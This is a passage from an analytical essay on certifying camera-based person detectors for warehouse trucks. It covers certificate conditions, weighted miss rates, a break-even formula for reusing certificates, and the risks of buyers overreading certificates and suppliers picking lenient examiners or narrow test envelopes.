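| Hardware | Rate of dangerous faults that the diagnostics don't catch | A fault that looks like an empty aisle |
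| Operating envelope | Indoors, no fog, at least 20 lux, truck speed up to 3.5 m/s | Untested surroundings |
| Sensor and mounting | Supplied camera only, 1.6 to 2.0 m high, view clear with the load raised | A different view of the same scene |
| Behaviour on failure | Reports "unavailable" if the lens is dirty or the light too low; the truck must then slow down or stop | Driving on without a working detector |
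| Integrator's tests | Stopping distance with a full load; 300 staged approaches, some by kneeling people | Effects of the truck and the mounting |
| Permitted changes | Alarm threshold from 0.4 to 0.6; drivers that deliver identical images; retrained models only after a new test against the original | Many small changes that add up |
| Incident reports | Integrator tells the maker about any injury or known miss within 7 days; maker tells the certifying body and all buyers | A weakness that only one buyer knows about |
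| Expiry and withdrawal | Three years, with a yearly audit; the body may suspend single conditions | Outdated evidence |

The upper limits hold with 95 percent confidence if each person counts as an independent test. Consider a night warehouse where 20 percent of encounters happen in good light, 50 percent in dim light with plain clothing and 30 percent in dim light with reflective clothing. Weighting the measured rates by these shares gives an overall miss rate of about 2.5 percent, while weighting the upper limits gives about 3.2 percent. A cautious truck maker would plan with the higher figure. The certifying body should measure all these miss rates at a threshold of 0.6, the least sensitive setting it permits.

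Certifiers have some experience with operating envelopes. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a certificate for a SICK scanner that has to work in fog, rain and snow. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the specification behind it, IEC TS 62998, defines indoor and outdoor tests for conditions that affect detection. It also notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks as well as people. A detector's certificate should also specify which of these it must detect. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists the next version of the specification, which is still a draft.

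The manual for a certified radar that detects people, available from manualedistruzioni.it, offers a precedent for the integrator's tests. It requires the integrator to keep the radar's view unobstructed and to validate the system again after any change to its configuration. The same rule should apply to the camera, so that a warehouse that moves it by half a metre has to repeat the staged approaches.

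The entry on failure behaviour can't cover ordinary misses, but the truck maker can work out from the miss rates how often it will need its other protection, such as a second sensor.

Withdrawal would be less drastic if the certifying body could suspend single conditions. If several buyers report that the component fails to detect people in reflective clothing at night, the body could suspend the certificate for that condition and leave the rest in force. Trucks in well-lit buildings could keep running, while a warehouse operating at night would have to lower its speed limit or turn on more lights. If the certificate gave only an overall miss rate, the body would have to stop every truck or none.

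### How many hosts it takes to save money

Nobody will pay for such a certificate unless reuse saves more than it costs. Let M be the cost of certifying the module, C the cost of a full assessment for one host that doesn't use the certificate, and I the cost of integrating the certified module and testing the result. For n hosts, separate assessments cost n × C and a shared certificate costs M + n × I. The two are equal when

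n = M / (C − I)

Suppose that M is 400,000 euros, C is 100,000 and I is 40,000. M is larger than C because the body has to test the detector in every condition on the certificate, while a single truck maker tests only the conditions its own trucks will meet. M / (C − I) is then about 6.7, so the certificate saves money from the seventh host onward. If integration costs 90,000 euros instead, the costs are equal only at the fortieth host.

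Here, "host" means a design. A truck maker that sells 5,000 identical trucks counts as one host, and may do just as well with its own assessment. The certificate saves the most when many small manufacturers each make a few machines.

These figures are illustrative, and All About Circuits gives no amounts for the time and cost that NVIDIA's scheme should save. But the formula shows that I is the cost that matters most. It is small compared with C for a Wi-Fi module but could easily be most of C for a detector, because most of the safety argument depends on the host.

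Updates raise the break-even number of hosts further. If the detector's maker retrains the model once a year and each integrator spends 10,000 euros on repeating its tests, I rises from 40,000 to 90,000 after five updates. The certificate then needs forty hosts to break even against truck makers that assess one model and never change it, even if the body tests the new versions for free. This favors fewer, larger updates, although it shouldn't delay correcting a dangerous weakness.

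A wider envelope costs more to certify but can pay off sooner. Suppose the 400,000-euro certificate covers only well-lit buildings, and only a third of interested machine makers can use it. It then takes about 21 interested makers to reach the seven customers needed to break even. If another 200,000 euros of tests in dim light doubles the share to two thirds, the certificate needs ten customers to break even, but it takes only 15 interested makers to reach that number.

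The calculation leaves out manufacturers that could never afford C. Without a certified detector, they may use no detector at all, so the benefit in their case is fewer injuries rather than lower costs.

### Buyers who read too much into a certificate

People are more likely to repeat the word "certified" than the conditions attached to it. In March 2026 NVIDIA told customers that a Halos Certified product "meets the highest standards for safety, cybersecurity, and AI integrity". The current page is worded more carefully and limits the designation to the product and requirements that the lab inspected. Small machine makers are the most likely to buy a certified detector, and probably also the most likely to take its certificate as proof that their machine is safe.

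Certificates often carry a warning against this. TÜV Rheinland (2024) states in a certificate for the German engineering company embeX that the certificate doesn't replace approval of specific safety systems. The warning is accurate, but it does little to protect a worker standing behind a truck if the truck's maker didn't read it. The body-worn radios also came with instructions, but US authorities still turned them away at the border.

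Leaving the certificate incomplete until the integrator has filled in its part would be more effective. The detector's certificate could end with blank lines for the camera height, the top speed, the measured stopping distance and the number of people missed in the staged approaches. It would apply to a truck design only once the truck maker had entered these figures and signed them. Companies that combine medical devices in the EU already sign a statement about compatibility. A truck maker that measures a stopping distance of 5.2 metres and has to write it next to a detection range of 5 metres will probably notice that the truck needs more distance to stop than the detector provides.

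This adds almost nothing to I, because the integrator has to run the tests anyway. A dishonest integrator can invent the figures, so the certifying body should visit a sample of hosts each year. The visits would also produce a record of how often integrators keep to the conditions, something the FCC's system lacks.

### Suppliers who choose their examiner

Detector companies choose and pay the body that certifies them. A body that fails many products may lose customers to one that fails few, and the truck maker sees a certificate whichever body issued it. The incentives are more complicated when the examiner also sells the platform, as NVIDIA does. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, treats the lab as part of NVIDIA's commercial strategy. NVIDIA gains when products built on its chips pass quickly, but it would also suffer if a Halos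 Certified robot injured somebody. If the six bodies that recognise the lab accepted its reports without checking them, a mistake by the lab could affect certificates from all six.

The usual safeguard is accreditation, which ANAB regards as independent verification that a lab works competently, consistently and impartially. But an accreditor mainly examines how a body works, and two accredited bodies could still choose test images of very different difficulty. A stronger safeguard would be to make every body test every detector on the same secret collection of images, held by an organisation that doesn't sell certificates. A detector would then get the same miss rates wherever its maker applied. The organisation would have to keep adding new images, and the cost would become part of M.

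A supplier can also get a flattering certificate from a strict body by asking for a narrow envelope. If the detector company leaves reflective clothing in dim light out of its application, the worst miss rate on the certificate falls from 5 to 2 percent. The certificate is still accurate, but the night warehouse can't use it. A buyer comparing two detectors by their worst figure will also prefer the one whose tests left more out.

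Standards bodies could prevent this by defining classes of use, such as "indoor warehouse, day and night", with a fixed list of conditions for each. A supplier could choose which classes to apply for, but would have to publish a miss rate for every condition in them. The people who write the list would need to know warehouses well and avoid adding every rare condition they can think of. If the list is so long that no company can afford the tests, warehouses will have to keep using laser scanners and uncertified cameras.
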